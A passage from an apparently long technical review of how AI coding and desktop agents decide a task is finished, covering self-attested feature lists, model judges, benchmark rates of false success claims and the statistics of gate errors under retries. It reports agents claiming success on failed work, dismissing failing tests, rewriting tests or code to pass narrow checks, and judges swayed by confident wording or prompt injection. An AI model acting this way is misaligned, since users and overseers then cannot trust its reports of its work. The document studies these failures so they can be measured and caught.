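A user who writes the checks knows what the result is for, and can test requirements that the instruction left out because they seemed too obvious to state. For example, the owner of the invoicing business knows that cancelled invoices don't belong in the export, but may never have written this down. However, many users can't write shell commands, and those who can may not want to spend an hour checking a task they delegated to save time.

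An agent can draft the checks for the user to confirm, but the user may approve a page of code without understanding it. It helps if the agent asks about expected results instead, such as "March should contain 214 invoices, without the cancelled number 1190. Is that right?" The user can answer this without reading any code. The user should confirm the answers before the agent starts the task, because checks written afterwards may describe what the agent's program does rather than what the user asked for.

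Having an agent write the checks alone avoids waiting for the user and can be cheap. Huang and colleagues spent about $1.08 per accepted task on generation, including the instructions and solutions. They could safely let the agent do the work before it wrote the checks because they used those checks to test other agents. But when one agent interprets the request, does the work and writes the checks, a misreading of the request affects both the work and the checks.

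Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a version of this arrangement for projects that take many sessions. Agents tended to attempt a whole application at once, and in later sessions they would see that some features existed and declare the project finished. Anthropic therefore had an initial agent expand the user's request into a list of features, which had more than 200 entries for a copy of the claude.ai website. Each entry describes a feature, lists the steps for testing it and has a field called `passes`, which starts as `false`. For example, the steps for testing the new chat button include clicking it, confirming that a new conversation appears and looking for that conversation in the sidebar.

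Marking every feature as failing at the start gives later agents a record of what remains to be done, but it isn't the same as running a check and watching it fail. The entries are instructions for an agent to follow, and the agent records the result itself. The list is therefore a self-attested check, meaning that the party being judged supplies the value that determines the verdict.

According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's work, agents marked features as complete without testing them as a user would. They sometimes ran unit tests, which check small parts of a program, but still missed that a feature didn't work. Giving them a tool for controlling a browser helped considerably. However, the tool couldn't show the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that used those boxes had more bugs.

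Anthropic also told the agents that removing or editing tests was unacceptable. It stored the list as JSON because the model was less likely to change or delete entries in JSON than in Markdown. Both measures make tampering less likely, but an agent with write access can still change any entry. A stop hook could prevent this by keeping the list in a protected folder and setting `passes` only after a command exits with 0.

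In a later project, Anthropic divided the work between a planner, a generator that wrote the program and an evaluator that tested it. Before each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until they agreed. The stage for a game-making program's level editor had 27 criteria. A second agent can catch a criterion that is too easy or missing, but neither agent has access to what the user left out of the request. The planner expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features, so the checks covered many things the user hadn't asked for.

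### Criteria that no command settles

Part of a visual criterion can often become a command. A program can calculate the contrast between text and background or detect a button that extends beyond the screen, but it can't determine whether a page looks original. In the same project, Anthropic had a model grade designs for overall coherence, originality, technical execution and usability. The model opened the page in a browser, took screenshots and wrote a critique for the generator. Anthropic gave it examples of graded designs so that its scores would match the preferences of the person who ran the project.

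The scores generally improved over 5 to 15 rounds, but that person sometimes preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one. The wording of the criteria also affected the designs. A phrase about museum quality made them look more alike. Even on ordinary bugs, early versions of the evaluator would identify a real problem, decide that it wasn't serious and approve the work. Anthropic found it easier to make a separate evaluator more sceptical than to make the generator criticise its own work. That still took several rounds of changes to the evaluator's instructions, and the evaluator continued to miss some bugs.

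For physical tasks, a command can only read what sensors have recorded. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is supposed to pick up a cup but closes its gripper on empty air. The controller reports that the arm followed its planned path, and the planner reports that every tool call returned without an error, but the cup is still on the table. The paper's system bases its verdict on evidence about the outcome instead of the controller's return code, and the verdict can be success, failure or a need to plan again.

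A command could read the width of the closed gripper and fail if it's zero, which would catch the empty grasp. It would still pass if the robot had picked up the wrong cup, so the check might also need a camera and a model to interpret the image, and the exit code would then depend on the model's judgement.

### How well do models judge completion?

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) measured two model-based gates on agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots, using small models that fit on a single machine. In one gate, a verifier, the model examines the current screenshot and recent steps and decides whether there is direct evidence that the task is complete. The other gate uses a vote. When the agent proposes to stop, the harness prompts the same model for four more possible next actions and accepts the stop only if every valid answer is also to stop.

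They compared the gates on OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks with automatic grading, using a version of the Qwen3-VL model.

| Measure | Verifier | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of accepted stops where the task had succeeded | 54.3% | 56.7% |
| Recall: share of successful tasks where the gate accepted the stop | 96.6% | 100% |
| Specificity: share of failed tasks where the gate refused the stop | 15.2% | 26.3% |

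Both gates let most failed work through. The vote accepted 101 of 137 failed tasks, so its false-accept rate (the probability that a gate passes defective work) was about 74%. Accepting every stop would have given a precision of 49% on the same tasks, and the vote raised precision by less than eight percentage points.

The perfect recall may be overstated. OSWorld doesn't record whether the work was complete at each attempt to stop, so Lee and Choi used the final result of the task as a proxy. Their comparison counts no refusals among successful tasks, but they report elsewhere that 18 of the 132 successful tasks included at least one refused stop. The comparison apparently ignores refusals that were followed by a later acceptance. In some of those 18 tasks, the agent may already have finished when the gate first refused to let it stop.

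A weak gate can still help. With OpenCUA-7B, another small model, the unanimous vote raised the share of completed tasks from 26.1% to 30.6%. False claims of success fell from about 241 to 172 per run over 361 tasks, although more agents ran out of steps. A majority vote changed little, because most of the samples usually repeated the agent's mistaken decision to stop. These results come from small models judging their own work, so a larger or separate judge may do better.

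### Requiring both a check and a model judge

A gate can combine a model judge with a deterministic check, one that always gives the same verdict on the same work. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that if the gate requires both to pass, adding the judge can't raise the false-accept rate. Call the deterministic check *D* and the judge *J*. Defective work gets through only if both accept it, and this can't happen more often than *D* accepts it alone:

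P(*D* and *J* accept | defective work) ≤ P(*D* accepts | defective work)

For correct work, the inequality runs the other way. The gate refuses if either one refuses:

P(*D* or *J* refuses | correct work) ≥ P(*D* refuses | correct work)

The false-reject rate, the probability that a gate refuses correct work, can therefore rise but can't fall. Neither result depends on how accurate the judge is or whether it makes the same mistakes as the check.

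Suppose a check wrongly accepts 20 of 100 defective exports and wrongly refuses 4 of 100 correct ones. A judge then examines every export the check accepted. If the judge refuses 5 of the 20 defective exports and 10 of the 96 correct ones, the check and judge together accept 15 defective exports and refuse 14 correct ones. A judge that accepted everything would leave these counts at 20 and 4.

Requiring both the judge and the deterministic check to pass the work also limits the damage from prompt injection, which is text in the agent's work meant to manipulate the judge. Such text may cause the judge to accept the work, but the deterministic check still has to pass. If the gate needed only one of the two to pass, a manipulated judge could approve work that failed the check. Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness always requires both.

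The guarantee is relative to the deterministic check, which may not test the relevant criterion at all. For example, a website's test suite might accept every ugly page whose buttons work. Its false-accept rate for defects in appearance is then 100%, and the combined gate is exactly as reliable as the judge at catching them.

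## How often do agents report success that a check does not confirm?

Agents often report success on work that then fails a check. Published rates of these false claims range from under 10% to 100%, partly because researchers divide by different totals. Some divide by all claims of success and others by all failures, which can give very different rates for the same sessions.

### Two ways to count false claims

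A session can end in four ways, depending on whether the agent states success and whether the work passes independent checks.

| | Work passes the checks | Work fails the checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent states success** | *a*: confirmed claim | *b*: false claim |
| **Agent doesn't state success** | *c*: unclaimed success | *d*: unclaimed failure |

Dividing a cell by the total of its row or column gives a rate:

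- *b* / (*a* + *b*) is the share of claims that are false. A user who has just read that the work is done needs this rate. The remaining claims, *a* / (*a* + *b*), hold up.
- *b* / (*b* + *d*) is the share of failures that the agent reports as success. Someone who reads only the reports would miss these failures. The remaining failures, *d* / (*b* + *d*), at least arrive without a claim of success.
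- *c* / (*a* + *c*) is the share of successes that the agent doesn't claim. A user might redo or discard this work although nothing is wrong with it.

Suppose one agent attempts 100 exports for the invoicing business, gets 90 right and reports success every time. Only 10% of its success claims are false, but it reports all of its failures as successes. A weaker agent attempts the same 100 exports and gets 20 right. It reports success on those 20 and on 20 of its 80 failures, so half of its success claims are false, although it reports only 25% of its failures as successes. The weaker agent is more likely to admit a failure, but its success claims deserve less trust because it fails much more often.

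A similar gap appears in real data. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, from eight models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program grades each run by comparing the final state of the database with the state the task requires, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani used text patterns to sort the closing messages of the failed runs. A message counted as a false success if it asserted a completed action, such as a refund, and contained no admission of failure or handover to a human.

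By this measure, 616 failures, or 36%, looked like successes. Another 44% ended with an honest message, and the rest were ambiguous. A manual check of 200 messages agreed with the patterns in 91.5% of cases.

Advani didn't sort the closing messages of the successful runs, so the share of success claims that were false has to be estimated. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success, then 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or 7%. The share would be higher if some successful runs ended without one. A customer who was told that a refund had gone through could therefore usually believe it, even though more than a third of the failed runs ended with a false claim of success.

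The 36% average covers individual models that ranged from 13% to 79%, with Qwen3-Max-Thinking the highest. The rate was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom. Advani suggests that false claims may be discouraged in telecom tasks because the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. It's hard to tell from a single domain of this kind, especially since telecom tasks also involve troubleshooting a device, where a customer notices quickly if nothing has changed.

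### Long programming tasks

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) sampled reports from both passed and failed work, so its figures give both rates. In its benchmark, an agent works through 5 to 15 large requests, called steps, on one codebase, with two to four hours for each step. One step is to upgrade an interpreter for the Lua programming language from version 5.3 to 5.4. After each step, a verifier grades the work, mostly with held-out tests, which the agent never sees.

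The sample contains 2,157 steps by nine recent models. For each model, it includes 140 to 143 failed steps and 91 to 100 passed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the final reports without knowing which model wrote them or whether the work had passed. A report counted as a claim of success only if it presented the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. A second round of labelling on 209 steps gave the same label 94.5% of the time, so the labels are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

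Zeng and colleagues weighted the results by how many steps each model actually passed and failed. Scaled to 100 steps, their percentages give this table:

| | Step passed | Step failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported complete, no shortcoming named** | 26 | 34 |
| **Any other ending** | 9 | 31 |

Agents' claims of success were false 57% of the time, and agents reported 52% of their failures as successes. These two rates are close only because the table contains almost as many confirmed claims as failures that agents did not report as successes. A claim of success also gave the user little information, since 57% of the steps claimed as successes had failed, compared with 65% of all steps.

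Some models' reports were more informative than others. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of all its steps but only 26% of those it reported as complete. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 51% and 38%. Grok 4.7 failed 86% of all its steps and 82% of those it reported as complete, so its reports of completion were almost uninformative. The two Claude models named a shortcoming in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

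Few of the failing agents had run out of time, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of its time, leaving 77 to 93 minutes. Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro, however, often worked until the time limit.

In 26% of the failed steps, the agent named a specific failing check or missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Agents cited the time budget as their reason for stopping in only 3% of reports on failed steps, and 19% of failed steps ended without a report. Naming the problem was honest, but the user still received unfinished work. A completion gate that ran the failing check would have prevented the agent from stopping there, though nobody knows how many of these agents could have fixed the problem in the time left.

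The 57% probably overstates how often an agent makes a new mistake and then reports success. Each step starts from the agent's own earlier code, and most verifiers also test what earlier steps should have achieved, so one early error can make several later claims false. Agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a pass but 14% of those that followed a failure.

Some tasks also ask the agent to make code faster, and a step in these tasks fails unless the resulting code runs faster than a reference solution. In 88% of the failed steps, the program produced correct output but ran too slowly. An agent that reports such a step as complete is wrong about whether it passed, but it may have improved the code substantially.

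### When agents can only submit

Many benchmarks count a submission as a claim of success. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten models chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent calls a submit tool each time it judges that its code meets the current request. Held-out tests then grade the code, but the agent never receives the result, and the next request builds on whatever it submitted.

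Of 55,487 submissions, 8.6% failed, which means that share of the agents' claims of success was false. The rate ranged from 4.2% to 12.6% by model. Every failure that Cuadron and Gupta classified followed a submission, so 100% of those failures were reported as success. This is mostly because the benchmark doesn't give agents a separate way to submit work as unfinished.

The closing messages are better evidence of what the agents claimed. Cuadron and Gupta took 300 failed and 300 accepted submissions from earlier runs with five models. Agents claimed success without hedging in 79% of the failed submissions and 70% of the accepted ones. The difference comes mainly from Claude Fable 5, which claimed success in 65% of its failed submissions and 27% of its accepted ones. For the other four models together, the evidence doesn't show a clear difference.

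Some failures may be due to the tests. One model labelled each of the 4,787 failures in the main runs by cause, and a second model re-examined 1,733 that the first had attributed to the benchmark or left unexplained. The second model classified 795 of these, about 17% of all failures, as cases where a held-out test was stricter than the written request or contradicted it. Cuadron and Gupta treat these labels as indicative because no person checked them, but the labels suggest that a noticeable minority of the "false" claims were defensible.

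A higher rate appears in Mehta's (2026) analysis of 1,750 coding sessions, which covered 50 tasks and four models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports that one of the models submitted an answer in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks according to an external check. If each submission counts as a claim of success, 56% of that model's claims were false. Jarmak warns against treating this as a general failure rate, and it describes only one of the four models. The failures were often confident and consistent across repeated runs, so comparing answers from two runs wouldn't have exposed them.

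Weak models also tend to submit rather than give up. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent ended 93% of its unsolved runs by submitting a patch that the tests rejected, and hit the time limit in only 0.4% of them.

Advani studied agents in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks such as payments and shopping, where the agent writes either "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the result, so their reports carried no information, and Advani excluded them. In the other two designs, 76% of the failed runs that recorded a status recorded "success". Those runs used older models such as GPT-4o, so the 76% is weak evidence about current ones.

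Jarmak also describes an experiment by Park and Choi (2026) in which an agent judged its own progress over 54 rounds of work. The agent claimed an improvement every time, but 56% of the rounds changed nothing or made the result worse. A gate that relied on the agent's verdict accepted all 54 rounds, and the agent's best result got 19% worse. On another task, where the finished work showed whether it was correct, the agent's verdicts matched the measured results.

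### False claims in real sessions

Benchmarks check every claim of success, but users usually discover a false one when they try to use the work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used a model to find places where a developer corrected the agent or complained about its work. A second pass removed poorly supported cases, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

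The agent misreported the state of its own work in 23% of the cases. In one session, a developer asked it to check again, item by item, whether task 211 was complete and working. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation and code and run a verification, and that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error because the `extra_ips` column didn't exist. When asked to verify its work, the agent had made a more detailed claim, but it evidently hadn't tested adding an address.

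The 23% is a share of developers' complaints, so it can't be compared with either benchmark rate. True claims rarely lead to complaints, and false claims that nobody noticed aren't in the data. Developers may also have fixed some problems without mentioning them to the agent.

Over the period, complaints became less frequent per message, but a growing share of them concerned inaccurate reports. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than honest reporting. The rise is probably partly due to a change in the mix of agents, because command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months and inaccurate reports make up 27% of complaints about command-line agents, compared with 20% for agents built into an editor. Within each group, the share rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

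### Can another model spot a false claim?

Models that judge an agent's success by reading its transcript are easily misled, though this would take fewer resources than running a check. Advani tested five judge models on 295 tau2-bench runs with five different prompts, and in a further trial gave them the full task specification. The judges were scored by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1, and no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65. Judges gave higher scores for completion when the transcript contained confident phrases such as "successfully", whether or not the task had succeeded.

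Some of those judges, including GPT-4o, are now dated, but newer models also struggle to review code. Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models judge 1,090 wrong implementations and a correct counterpart for each. The verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models accepted less of it, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

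A much simpler program that used only word frequencies did better than Advani's judges, reaching 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It was trained on runs that the benchmark had already graded, so a company that wanted such a detector for its own agent would first have to check enough of the agent's work to know which claims were false.

### Why the claims are wrong

An agent's claim of success can be wrong because the agent ran no check, dismissed a failing one, or passed one that was too narrow. Cuadron and Gupta counted what agents did before each of the 55,487 submissions, which gives a rough idea of how common these causes are.

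| What the agent did before a submission that failed | Share of failed submissions |
|---|---|
| Ran no tests | 4% |
| Ran tests, but without a clean result | 37% |
| Ran tests with a clean result | 59% |

These agents ran tests before 97% of all submissions. Agents probably skip testing more often where no test suite exists. In AppWorld, for example, Advani found agents that only read information from an app, changed nothing, and then declared the task complete.

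The 37% includes agents that dismissed evidence of a real defect and agents that correctly ignored an old, unrelated failure. The sample of 300 failed submissions gives a narrower count. In 43 of them (14%), the agent's own test output named a test that later failed in grading, and that test was still failing when it last appeared in the output. The true number may be higher, because agents often print only a summary without test names.

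Zeng and colleagues describe two such cases in detail. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned "not a number" where the documentation required 0. The agent accepted this because the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Claude Fable 5.1 ran a type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data, and decided that the 11 methods the checker flagged were acceptable. In both cases, a check had already found a problem, so a gate that enforced the check's result could have kept the agent working.

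Such a gate wouldn't help with the 59% of failed submissions that followed a clean run. Agents were barely more likely to be right when they had passed their own tests. After a clean run, 8.3% of submissions failed, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. The tests were often too narrow or based on the same misunderstanding as the submission. On one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that lays out web pages. It passed every public test but calculated the wrong size for floats, which are boxes that text flows around. Only two public tests covered floats, compared with 22 held-out tests. On another task, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed two arguments in an email command to pass a test it had written, although the standard in its workspace specified the opposite order.

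In these cases the agent may report its test results truthfully. Cuadron and Gupta describe an example in which Claude Fable 5 worked on `lkml`, a Python library. Earlier requests had required the program to write a name followed by a space and an opening brace, with no colon, and the agent had done so correctly. The next request, in a new conversation, concerned a different function. When the agent ran the project's tests, two old tests failed because they still expected the colon. The agent confirmed that they had failed before its change, then added the colon, contrary to the earlier requests, and reported, "All 87 tests pass."

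That statement was true, since the agent had run the 87 tests and they had passed. But the change broke behavior that earlier requests had asked for, and two held-out tests failed. The mistake was to treat the old tests as a complete specification of the program, so more honest reporting wouldn't have prevented it. A stop hook that ran the project's own tests would have made matters worse by blocking the correct version and accepting the broken one.

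According to Zeng and colleagues, the main difference between runs that passed a step and runs that failed it was what the agents checked their work against. On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent test suite from packages available on the machine and fixed the bugs it exposed. Gemini 4 Argon tested its version only against OpenSSL, an existing implementation, and failed.

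## What does a pass tell an evaluator?

The previous section compared agents' claims with the results of checks and assumed those results were correct. But checks can be wrong too, so a pass is only evidence that the work is correct, and an evaluator needs to know how strong that evidence is.

### The gate as a classifier

Let α be the gate's false-accept rate, which concerns defective work, and β its false-reject rate, which concerns correct work. If *p* is the share of attempts that are correct, every attempt falls into one of four cells:

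| | Gate accepts | Gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct work** | *p*(1 − β) | *p*β |
| **Defective work** | (1 − *p*)α | (1 − *p*)(1 − α) |

Someone who knows only that the work passed knows that it belongs in the "accepts" column. The probability that it is correct is the top cell of that column divided by the column's total:

P(correct | pass) = *p*(1 − β) / [*p*(1 − β) + (1 − *p*)α]

Suppose an agent builds the invoice export 100 times and gets it right 60 times, so *p* = 0.6. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the gate accepts 57 of the 60 correct exports and 8 of the 40 defective ones. Of the 65 exports that pass, 57 are correct, or about 88%, compared with 60% of all 100. The gate refuses the other 35, 3 of which are correct.

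The share of passes that are wrong differs from α because it also depends on how often the agent's work is correct. In this example the gate passes 20% of the defective exports, but only 12% of the exports it passes are defective, because most exports were correct in the first place. If a weaker agent got 30% of its exports right, the same gate would accept an average of 28.5 correct and 14 defective exports out of 100, so 33% of the passes would be defective.

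*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same relationship in odds, the ratio of correct to defective work. A pass multiplies the odds by (1 − β)/α, which is 4.75 for this gate. Odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, become about 7.1, which is the same 88%. Trust in a pass depends more on α than on β. Halving α to 0.1 doubles the multiplier to 9.5, while eliminating false refusals (β = 0) raises it only to 5.

To use the formula, someone has to estimate α, β and *p* by grading a sample of attempts with a better method than the gate. People seldom do this. Bhardwaj and colleagues knew of no published α for a verifier tested on defects its author hadn't chosen, which is partly why they measured α for their own verifier.

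### What happens when the agent can try again

A completion gate sends refused work back, so a defective export may get several chances to pass. For the weaker agent, with *p* = 0.3 and the same α and β, the gate accepts correct work in 28.5% of runs on a single attempt, accepts defective work in 14%, and refuses the remaining 57.5%. If attempts are independent, the refused runs split in the same proportions on each new attempt.

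Let *s* be the probability that the gate accepts an attempt, here 0.285 + 0.14 = 0.425. With up to *N* attempts:

P(run ends in a false accept) = [(1 − *p*)α / *s*] × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*]

The formula for true accepts is the same with *p*(1 − β) in place of (1 − *p*)α.

| Attempts allowed | Correct work accepted | Defective work accepted | No pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 14% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 22% | 33% |
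| 3 | 54% | 27% | 19% |
| 5 | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 33% | 0% |

In every row, about 67% of the passes are correct. Under these assumptions, retries don't make a pass less reliable, but they turn some visible failures into passes, and about a third of those passes are wrong. The value of retries therefore depends on how much harm a defective export would do. A business that would notice a bad export immediately may want the extra attempts, while one that sends the file straight to its tax adviser may prefer to hear that the agent failed.

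The risk of a false pass is greatest when the agent can't do the task at all. Every attempt is then defective, and if a defective attempt passes with probability α, the probability that at least one of *m* attempts passes is 1 − (1 − α)^*m*. With α = 0.2, that is 20% for one attempt, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that a harness would issue the same certificate of completion whether it allowed one attempt or ten, although the quality of the work could differ greatly.

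The chance of an error also grows with the number of gated steps in a task. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the probability that at least one of *n* accepted steps is wrong as 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, where *q* is the probability for a single step. If 12% of accepted steps are defective, as in the first example, and the steps' errors are independent, a five-step task that passes every gate has a 48% chance of containing a defect.

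### Why attempts aren't independent

The retry calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being correct, regardless of earlier attempts, and that the gate's errors on different attempts are independent. A deterministic check breaks the second assumption because it gives the same verdict each time the same defect appears.

An agent might misspell the customers' names in every version of the export. None of the four invoicing commands reads that column, so the work would pass on the first attempt. Another agent might leave out the last day of the month every time, and the gate would reject every attempt. If all mistakes were this persistent, retries would leave false accepts at 14% and true accepts at 28.5%. For a deterministic check, α is the share of the agent's defective attempts whose defects the check can't detect.

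Real agents fall somewhere in between, because they read the refusal and change their work. An export might have misspelled names and be missing a day of invoices. The gate reports the missing invoices, the agent adds them, and the second version passes with the names still wrong. This feedback can raise the share of correct work well above what the independent calculation predicts, but the remaining defects are the ones the gate can't detect. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that α may also rise from one attempt to the next as an agent adapts to the gate's refusals, but they haven't collected enough attempts to test this.

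Tasks also differ in difficulty, so when the check rejects one solution, that is evidence that the next attempt will be wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that produce new solutions until one passes. They used the unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, as the acceptance check, and the much larger HumanEval+ test suite to decide which solutions were correct. In their simplified model of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Llama solves the easy tasks in 87% of attempts and the hard ones in 13%. All correct solutions pass the check, and so do a quarter of the wrong ones.

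With those values, a solution that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. The figure falls to 58% for a pass on the second attempt and 42% on the third. By the second attempt, 83% of the remaining tasks are hard ones, where most solutions that pass are wrong. A pass after several failed attempts therefore deserves less trust than a pass on the first, at least when the model gets no feedback between attempts.

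Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each false accept. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even if computation was free. They concluded that some weak models, even with unlimited attempts, could never match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. A weak model's accuracy can't exceed the share of its passes that are correct, and for those models that share was below GPT-4o's accuracy without a gate.

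Three later papers make the theory more exact, but none directly describes an agent that edits its previous attempt after reading an error message. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the retry formula above and extends it to tasks of varying difficulty and to mixtures of models. The paper still treats attempts on the same task as independent, and Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers could bias the results. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* lets the chance of acceptance vary between candidates but also assumes independent attempts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows how a sampling method's shortfall depends jointly on the verifier's errors and on how well the model's samples cover the good answers.

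Repeating a check does not make up for its flaws. A deterministic check gives the same verdict every time. A model judge's verdict may vary, but Iyengar found that judges tend to make the same mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 53% of wrong answers, compared with 51% for a single call. But on a set of difficult science questions, voting over nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Evaluators therefore have to measure whether more votes help for each kind of task.

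### What to report when a gate controls the stop

An evaluator can compare agents by running a test suite on their finished work and counting the passes. The count is uninformative when the same suite is also the completion gate, because every session that ends normally has passed it. The pass rate among those sessions is 100% for good and bad agents alike.

The retry formula shows roughly what this hides. The table below applies it to the gate from the earlier examples, with a limit of five independent attempts and two agents that get 60% and 30% of their individual attempts right.

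| | Agent right 60% of the time | Agent right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sessions that passed the gate | 100% | 100% |
| Sessions completed within five attempts | 99% | 94% |
| Completed sessions with correct work | 88% | 67% |
| All sessions with correct work | 87% | 63% |
| Refusals per session | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per correct export | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Completion rates differ only slightly between the agents. Only a held-out test that has no influence on when the session ends can show how much of the completed work is correct. The number of refusals shows how much the agent relied on the gate, and the cost has to include failed attempts.

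*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) used such a design with two small models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each model wrote programs for 72 Python, database and shell tasks. Public checks decided whether to accept a program or allow another attempt, and held-out tests graded the results only after both models had finished. Over all attempts, the public checks accepted 69 of Ornith's programs, of which 25 failed the held-out tests, and 62 of Gemma's, of which 11 failed.

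Using the public checks as the grade would have reversed the ranking. They accepted 54 of Ornith's first 72 answers and 49 of Gemma's, but only 37 of Ornith's accepted answers and 40 of Gemma's were correct. The difference between the models is too small to show that Gemma is better, but the reversal shows that an evaluator can't assume the checks' errors cancel out in a comparison.

The design also limited how much retries could help, because a wrong answer that passed the checks on the first attempt was never retried. Even if every retry had succeeded, Ornith would have solved at most 76% of the tasks and Gemma 88%. Many of the checks were weak. For 16 of the 40 Python problems, the description had no runnable examples, so the check only confirmed that the program loaded and contained a function with the right name.

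A held-out test has to differ in substance from the gate. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed all the false accepts if they had used the original HumanEval tests both to accept solutions and to grade them. Rykhtik's public and held-out tests came from the same benchmarks, and Rykhtik doesn't claim they are independent.

An agent's success rate also depends on how the evaluator counts unfinished sessions. If an agent gives up on hard tasks, the ones it completes are easier on average, so its success rate among completed sessions can rise while it solves fewer tasks. The protocol in *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training for agents, counts refusals and exhausted budgets as failures. It permits a rerun only when an infrastructure fault invalidated an attempt, and keeps the rerun in the record.

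That protocol reports pass@3, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in three fresh attempts. This differs from the success rate of a gated session with three attempts. For an agent that is right 30% of the time, pass@3 would be 66% if the attempts were independent, but with the example gate, only 54% of sessions would deliver correct work. Pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of the three solutions is right, whereas a gated session delivers the first solution that passes the gate, even if it is wrong.

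### A joint score for model, harness and gate

When a gate decides whether work is finished, the result depends on the gate as well as the model. With the example gate and five attempts, an agent that is right 30% of the time delivers correct work in 63% of its sessions, compared with 50% for a better agent that is right half the time but has no gate. A leaderboard that listed these results by model name alone would rank the weaker model higher.

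A gate can also lower a score. Iyengar examined 22 attempts by one agent at each of 492 issues from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. With a single attempt per issue and no check, the agent solved 32.5% of the issues. When the same patches also needed a score of at least 0.5 from a model-based verifier, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

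α depends on the model as well as the gate. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak older model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes tend to be subtler, so simple tests miss more of them.

This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that passes by weaker models were more often false, because a strong model also makes fewer mistakes. If Vicuna-7B got 10 of 100 answers right and GPT-4o got 90, about 1 wrong answer from Vicuna and 3 from GPT-4o would pass, making up roughly 12% of Vicuna's passes and 3% of GPT-4o's. A team that upgrades its model can therefore expect more reliable passes, even though its gate becomes worse at catching the remaining mistakes. The team also has to measure α again, because the old value no longer applies.

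Jarmak argues that people evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. A usable report on a gated agent would therefore include the harness, the gate's commands and their version, the limit on attempts, and what the agent is told when the gate refuses its work. An evaluator can keep all of these fixed to compare two models, or keep the model fixed and vary the gate to measure what the gate contributes, as the next section does. For each model, Rykhtik started the procedures being compared from the same first answer, so that luck on the first attempt couldn't favour one of them.

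### What a pass covers

An evaluator can draw too much from a correct verdict. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave two models the records of 16 checks and asked them to report the facts, the verdict and what the verdict covered. Some of the records were incomplete. Of 128 requested answers, 122 came back in a usable form, and all 122 had the right verdict. An evaluator who scored only the verdicts would have missed the 16 answers that misreported facts and another 11 that claimed more than the evidence supported.

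Models can also conclude too little from the evidence. In one part of an earlier experiment, a model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 answers but gave the right verdict in only 32. In the other eight, it declined to reach a verdict although the facts were sufficient. Gao warns against treating repeated answers about the same tasks as independent, so these numbers don't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary use.

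Gao also studied 118 attempts to repair bugs in 31 tasks. One task concerned Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Programs often hold text in memory before writing it out, and calling `flush()` should write it immediately. Django had a wrapper around an output stream whose `flush()` did nothing. The test for the fix ran these steps:

```python
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
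stdout.write('OK')
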